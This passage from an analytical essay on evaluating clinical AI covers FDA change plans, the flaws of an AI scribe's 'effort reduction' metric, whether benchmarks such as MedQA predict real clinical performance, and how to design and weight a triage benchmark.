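Some effects appear only after months of use. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted bowel examinations before AI became routine at their centres and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some of their skill by relying on the software. The study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients could also have contributed.

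### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI systems as devices, and a maker may need new permission before changing one. If the maker includes a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing future updates and how it will test them, it can make those updates without applying again. The FDA issued its current recommendations for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies have to carry out the changes exactly as planned.

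Such plans suit updates the maker can foresee, such as retraining on more scans. They are less useful to a hospital whose LLM supplier replaces the whole model. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI devices did not use a plan between 2023 and 2025, which the researchers called a missed opportunity.

The FDA's position on performance after launch is less settled. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes draft guidance under which makers would propose a plan for detecting changes in performance and their causes, such as a shift in the input data. The FDA has also asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. The priorities listed in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general. According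 to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance were still to come in 2026.

Hogan Lovells also reports that the FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. This makes sense if clinicians can tell good advice from bad. The health workers in Kano could barely do so, and Penda's officers often ignored advice that experts considered sound. American doctors have more training and may do better, but this should be tested before anyone relies on it as a safeguard. In Kenya, the device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

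### A live measure that can mislead

Data from real use can be as misleading as an exam score. AI scribes, which draft the notes of a visit for the clinician to correct and sign, produce a great deal of it. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, propose to judge such systems by how little of the draft clinicians change. Both work for Knowtex, a company that sells one. Their measure is

effort reduction = amount of draft text kept / total amount of draft text

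Across more than a million signed notes in 13 specialties, clinicians kept 97.99% of the text that Knowtex's system had drafted, but this does not mean the drafts were 98% accurate.

Suppose a scribe drafts a 300-word note on the tired 58-year-old woman and leaves out the cough she mentioned on her way to the door.

| What the GP does | Effort reduction |
|---|---|
| Signs the note without reading it | 100% |
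| Adds 200 words about the cough | 100% |
| Deletes "never" from "she has never smoked" | 99.7% |
| Gives up on the draft and doesn't sign it | Not counted |

The second GP wrote two-fifths of the final note and the third corrected a serious error, yet both drafts score almost perfectly. The fourth draft was useless but doesn't affect the average. The first GP's note is the most dangerous of the four, because the next doctor to read it won't know about the cough.

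Kang and Zhang acknowledge most of these problems. They state that text clinicians accept is not necessarily correct. Their own rules require companies to report how much of the final note the system wrote and what share of drafts clinicians signed, but they withhold both figures for Knowtex. They admit that without these figures, readers can't tell whether clinicians kept useful medical content or standard phrases they never meant to change. The system also reuses material from earlier notes, which doctors may leave in place without reading. Clinicians who disliked the product could stop using it and drop out of the data.

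The time clinicians spend on each note would help show whether they read it, since a note kept in full after two seconds has probably not been read. Kang and Zhang suggest this check but report no times. Knowtex also audits a sample of signed notes for factual errors but keeps the results internal, and they would be much better evidence of quality than the 97.99%.

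## How can we tell whether a benchmark predicts clinical performance?

No hospital can run a trial of every system it might buy. The Penda trial needed 9,691 patients to test a single tool and still found no clear effect. Hospitals would benefit from a cheaper test with predictive validity, meaning that its scores predict performance in actual care. A realistic test doesn't necessarily have this property. The simulated patients in the Oxford study resembled real use more closely than exam questions do, but results with them didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. An artificial-looking exam could predict clinical performance well if both depended on the same abilities. We can only tell whether a benchmark has predictive validity by comparing its scores with results from live care.

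According to *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, no current benchmark for clinical LLMs has been systematically tested against clinical performance. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) offers a checklist for medical benchmarks that includes correlation with clinical performance. But a benchmark can get full marks on that item for preliminary evidence, such as agreement between models and experts, without any test in live care.

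### What a correlation of 0.59 covers

The best-known figure comes from a meta-analysis. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 scores for 85 LLMs from 168 studies and compared them with the same models' scores on MedQA and other benchmarks. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. MedQA had the highest average correlation with what Kim and Yoon call real-world clinical performance, at 0.59.

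Most of the scores used to measure "clinical performance" came from other written tests. Two-thirds were for multiple-choice questions, and the rest were human ratings. MedQA scores correlated less strongly with scores on material that was less like an exam.

| Source of the clinical task | Tasks | Average correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Board exams | 19 | 0.76 |
| Quizzes | 20 | 0.66 |
| Patients' frequently asked questions | 8 | 0.58 |
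| Written case histories | 34 | 0.54 |
| Other | 13 | 0.36 |

For tasks that involved extracting information from a text, the correlation was only 0.28.

Much of the 0.59 correlation may reflect general ability rather than medical knowledge. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, correlated at 0.54 with the clinical tasks, about the same as a large set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Larger and newer models tend to do better at both maths and medicine.

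The data were also limited. Each task included an average of 3.6 models, and with three models and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the scores they had. When they tested this method on known scores, its estimates were off by about two points on average, more than the gap between today's top models on MedQA.

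On the other hand, noise in the clinical scores could hide a stronger relationship. If reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of benchmark × reliability of clinical score)

With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.59. Kim and Yoon accepted studies with as few as 20 test cases, so the results could plausibly be very noisy, but nobody knows the actual reliabilities.

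Kim and Yoon also report a Kendall's correlation of 0.52, which is easier to interpret. If we ignore ties, the model with the higher MedQA score did better on the clinical task in (1 + 0.52)/2, or 76%, of pairs of models. That is a fair reason to prefer a model with a much higher MedQA score for another written task, but it does not give any model's error rate and is not evidence about live care.

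### How little ten systems can show

A study in live care would probably include far fewer than 85 models. For an ordinary correlation r, statisticians usually get a confidence interval by converting r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). With r = 0.59 and ten systems, z is 0.68 and the margin of error is 1.96/√7, or 0.74. Converting the limits back gives an interval from −0.06 to 0.89, so the benchmark might be nearly useless or very good.

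| Systems tested | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.59 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.06 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.29 to 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.45 to 0.70 |

The intervals assume that the systems are independent. Many hospital products run on the same few LLMs, so 30 products may provide much less information than 30 unrelated systems would.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the public ranking predicted the ranking on hidden tests in a contest for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams on planning tasks and −0.13 for 13 teams on carrying out tasks. The interval for the second figure ran from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to show that the public ranking had no predictive value.

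Hospitals also tend to choose among several good models, which makes prediction harder. Suppose that the candidates' benchmark scores vary only a quarter as much as the scores in the original study, while everything else about the relationship stays the same. With u = 0.25,

r among candidates = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

and a correlation of 0.59 falls to 0.18. In the cancer study, the five best models were too close to rank reliably.

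### Why the order may hold when accuracy falls

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) offers a simple explanation of why image classifiers can lose accuracy on new photographs and largely keep their order. Suppose that a test mixes easy and hard cases, and that every system makes κ times as many errors on the hard ones. If e is a system's error rate on easy cases and h is the share of hard cases, then

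error rate = e × (1 − h + κh)

The part in brackets is the same for every system, so a larger share of hard cases in the clinic multiplies every error rate by the same number and doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change if hard cases raise some systems' error rates by a larger factor than others'. In this invented example, hard cases make up 20% of the benchmark and 60% of the clinic's patients.

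| | Errors on easy cases | κ | Errors on benchmark | Errors in clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 4 | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| System B | 4% | 4 | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| System C | 2% | 10 | 5.6% | 12.8% |

Model A beats model B both on the benchmark and in the clinic. Model C beats B on the benchmark but does worse than B in the clinic, perhaps because C depends on complete notes.

Model rankings have proved very stable on photographs. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size. When they retrained the main ImageNet models on it, the models ranked in the same order.

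Results for medical images have been less consistent. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, trained 11 models on images from a Norwegian hospital, taken by small cameras that patients swallow. The models' ranking on the Norwegian images agreed well with their ranking on German images but only weakly with their ranking on images from Delhi. The best model on the Norwegian images also ranked first on one of the outside datasets but fell to the middle on the other. A ranking that holds at one new hospital may therefore not hold at another, so a validation study needs several sites.

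### A study that would measure predictive validity

Researchers could test a benchmark's forecasts in five steps.

1. Choose systems that hospitals might realistically buy, including close competitors, and fix their versions.
2. Run them all through the benchmark.
3. Before collecting live data, register the predicted ranking and a predicted error rate, with an interval, for each system at each site.
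4. Test the systems on consecutive patients at several sites. Have assessors judge the results without knowing which system produced them.
5. Compare the forecasts with the results, then repeat the study at new sites.

Silent evaluation makes it fairly easy to compare many systems that only read records, because 30 systems can process the same patients. Chatbots are harder to compare because they have to talk to patients, and no patient will describe the same symptoms to 30 of them. Researchers would have to assign patients to chatbots at random, with a clinician supervising, and could probably test only a handful of systems. A rank correlation based on six chatbots would be weak evidence. Testing six chatbots at five sites would still give 30 predicted error rates to check, though these would not be fully independent.

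The comparison should also include the cost of following the benchmark's advice:

regret = live error rate of the benchmark's top choice − live error rate of the best system

If the system a benchmark ranks first makes errors with 4% of patients and the best system does so with 3%, the regret is one percentage point, even if the rest of the ranking is wrong. Researchers should calculate the same figure for MedQA and for a general benchmark. If a new clinical benchmark doesn't lead to better choices than those two, it isn't worth its extra cost for choosing systems.

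They should also decide in advance what would count as failure. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues do this for their claim that leaderboards are a poor guide to deployment. One condition is that the top three systems drop out of the top five in at least 10% of new tests. They promise to publish the claim as refuted if their conditions are not met.

The live outcome should be something that happens to patients, or at least an error that independent clinicians can confirm. Users' ratings are easier to collect but may reward the wrong qualities. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let clinicians put their own questions to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. In the 153 choices they explained, clinicians mentioned depth and detail more often than accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that such preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety. In Kano, the health workers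 rated the LLM's help far more highly than the doctors who examined the patients did.

### A benchmark for urgent-care triage

Triage means deciding how soon and where a patient needs care. An urgent-care service might send someone to an emergency department, offer a same-day or routine appointment, or advise them to look after themselves at home. A realistic dynamic benchmark for this task could follow the rules below.

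| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Take consecutive contacts from several services, including people who stop replying |
| Hidden recent cases | Use contacts from the past few months, keep most of them secret and replace them regularly |
| Staged information | Show the opening message, then reveal a fact only if the system asks and the patient would know it |
| Real users | Have real people use each system for some of the cases, with a clinician supervising |
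| Deferral | Let the system hand the case to a nurse, at a fixed cost |
| Scoring | Weight each error by the harm it could cause |
| Retesting | Repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or its software |

Emergencies are rare, so the test needs a higher proportion of them than a service would normally see. Researchers can correct for this when they estimate the overall error rate. If emergencies make up 3% of contacts but 30% of test cases, each one counts as 0.03/0.30, or a tenth of a case.

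Keeping some cases private also lets researchers check whether a system has simply learned the public ones. For the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues released 30% of the cases and kept 70% private. To see how cheating would affect scores, they built two systems that had learned the public answers. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models they evaluated showed this pattern.

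Testing with real users is expensive, but a reanalysis of the Oxford experiment suggests that a benchmark without them could miss about half of the models' drop in accuracy. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) breaks the fall from 95% to 34% into steps. Accuracy dropped to 83% when patients rather than doctors wrote the question, and to 64% when the question became a conversation. A better benchmark could capture those 31 points. Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 to what people did with the answers, which they think only behavioural studies or trials can measure, though a benchmark that includes real users and records their final decisions would also capture some of that loss. This split comes from a single experiment on 2024 models, so it may not apply elsewhere.

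A system should defer when it lacks the facts to decide, but some cases are hard even with all the facts. *Measuring What Matters* (Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in its benchmark of medical audio, where "I don't know" is the correct response to missing information and a senior clinician settles questions that have no single correct answer.

### How the weights decide the winner

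NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24, and counts a failure to recommend necessary care as a harm. In triage, a missed emergency might add 24 penalty points and a needless trip to an emergency department one point. The table assumes that a handover to a nurse adds half a point. It compares three invented systems and two crude policies on 1,000 contacts, 30 of them emergencies.

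| | Missed emergencies | Needless trips | Handovers | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3 | 200 | 0 | 272 |
| System B | 6 | 50 | 0 | 194 |
| System C | 2 | 60 | 150 | 183 |
| Send everyone to an emergency department | 0 | 970 | 0 | 970 |
| Reassure everyone | 30 | 0 | 0 | 720 |

B does better than A with these weights, but A would do better than B if a missed emergency counted as more than 50 needless trips. C has the lowest score if the service has enough nurses for 150 handovers. Wu and colleagues chose the NOHARM weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, but that isn't evidence that patients would choose the same weights. A triage benchmark should therefore also include the raw counts, so that each service can apply its own weights.

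The trade-off between A and B also occurs in practice. The health technology vendor Cortico tested 20 models on 900 simulated patients and found that the safer models were safer because they escalated many harmless cases. A benchmark that counted only missed emergencies would reward this behaviour.

The crude policies are useful for comparison. In NOHARM, a "do nothing" policy carried more potential harm than any of the LLMs. Wu and colleagues warn that their harm rates apply to the selected cases and do not estimate how often patients are harmed in practice.

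### Cost, privacy, disputed answers and gaming

Raman and colleagues answer the objection about cost by saying that a few samples from the clinic are enough to test whether a benchmark's cases resemble real ones. That is true for large effects. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the Penda trial, detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 83% takes about 100 conversations in each group. Measuring rare errors takes many more cases. Distinguishing a system that misses 5% of emergencies from one that misses 8% takes about 1,055 emergencies per system, or about 35,000 contacts if 3% of contacts are emergencies. Adding emergencies from the archive reduces the number of contacts needed for the benchmark, but not for the live study that validates it.

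Privacy is easier to deal with, though rewriting cases to protect it makes them somewhat less realistic. For NOHARM, physicians rewrote each case, changing details such as exact ages and laboratory values while keeping the clinical problem. They also added missing details to some cases, which may have made those cases easier than the originals. A hospital could avoid rewriting by running the test on its own computers, but it would need AI companies' permission to install their models.

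Disputes about the right answer can change a ranking. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared LLM graders on the same material. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini gave an average score of 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude 57%. No unmodified model agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with one another on all five tasks. More structured marking seems to help. In NOHARM, three physicians rated each possible action in advance, so the automated grader only had to match a model's advice to the list. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. For triage, researchers can also check what happened to the patient over the following week. This would settle some disputes, though a patient may have recovered because of prompt treatment.

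Developers will also optimise for any test that influences sales. If the cases are secret, a system can't memorise the answers, but it can still learn general habits that score well, such as handing over every difficult case. The benchmark may then predict clinical performance less well, even though its questions have not leaked. Researchers would have to repeat the live comparison from time to time, particularly after scores rise quickly.

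### Where should the money go?

Nobody in this debate thinks a static test is enough to justify deployment, but Raman and colleagues call benchmarks an appropriate starting point. The case for using a static test as a first filter rests on results like Kim and Yoon's. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) also found that scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, predicted moderately well how eight small models ranked on a clinical task. A trial run on the task itself predicted the ranking better and needed no labelled data.

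Others want to move away from static tests. *MedArena* argues that evaluation must become more dynamic, because only a third of the questions clinicians asked resembled the factual recall that exams test. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports that the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues consider the current benchmarks a distraction. Wu and colleagues, who built NOHARM, call for strong government support for more sophisticated benchmarks based on real data.

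Raman and colleagues come closest to the view that money is better spent on trials. They argue that no benchmark can test what people do with a model's answers, so behavioural studies and randomised trials are needed to address the remaining uncertainty. They would still begin with benchmarks and run trials only to test the assumptions that matter most. They also want a public registry of LLM trials, so that hospitals can use each other's results instead of paying to repeat the trials. One difficulty with relying on trials, raised by Fosset and colleagues, is that a company may have replaced its software before the trial ends.

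Whether to use a benchmark to choose systems for trials depends on its predictive validity. Suppose that one in five candidate systems would help patients, and that a trial can reliably identify those that do. A health service that picked systems at random would need five trials on average to find one that helps. If two in five of the systems selected by a benchmark would help, the service would need only 2.5 trials on average, and the benchmark would be worth paying for if it cost less than the 2.5 trials it saved. If the benchmark did not raise the share, the service would still need five trials and would have wasted the money it spent on the benchmark.
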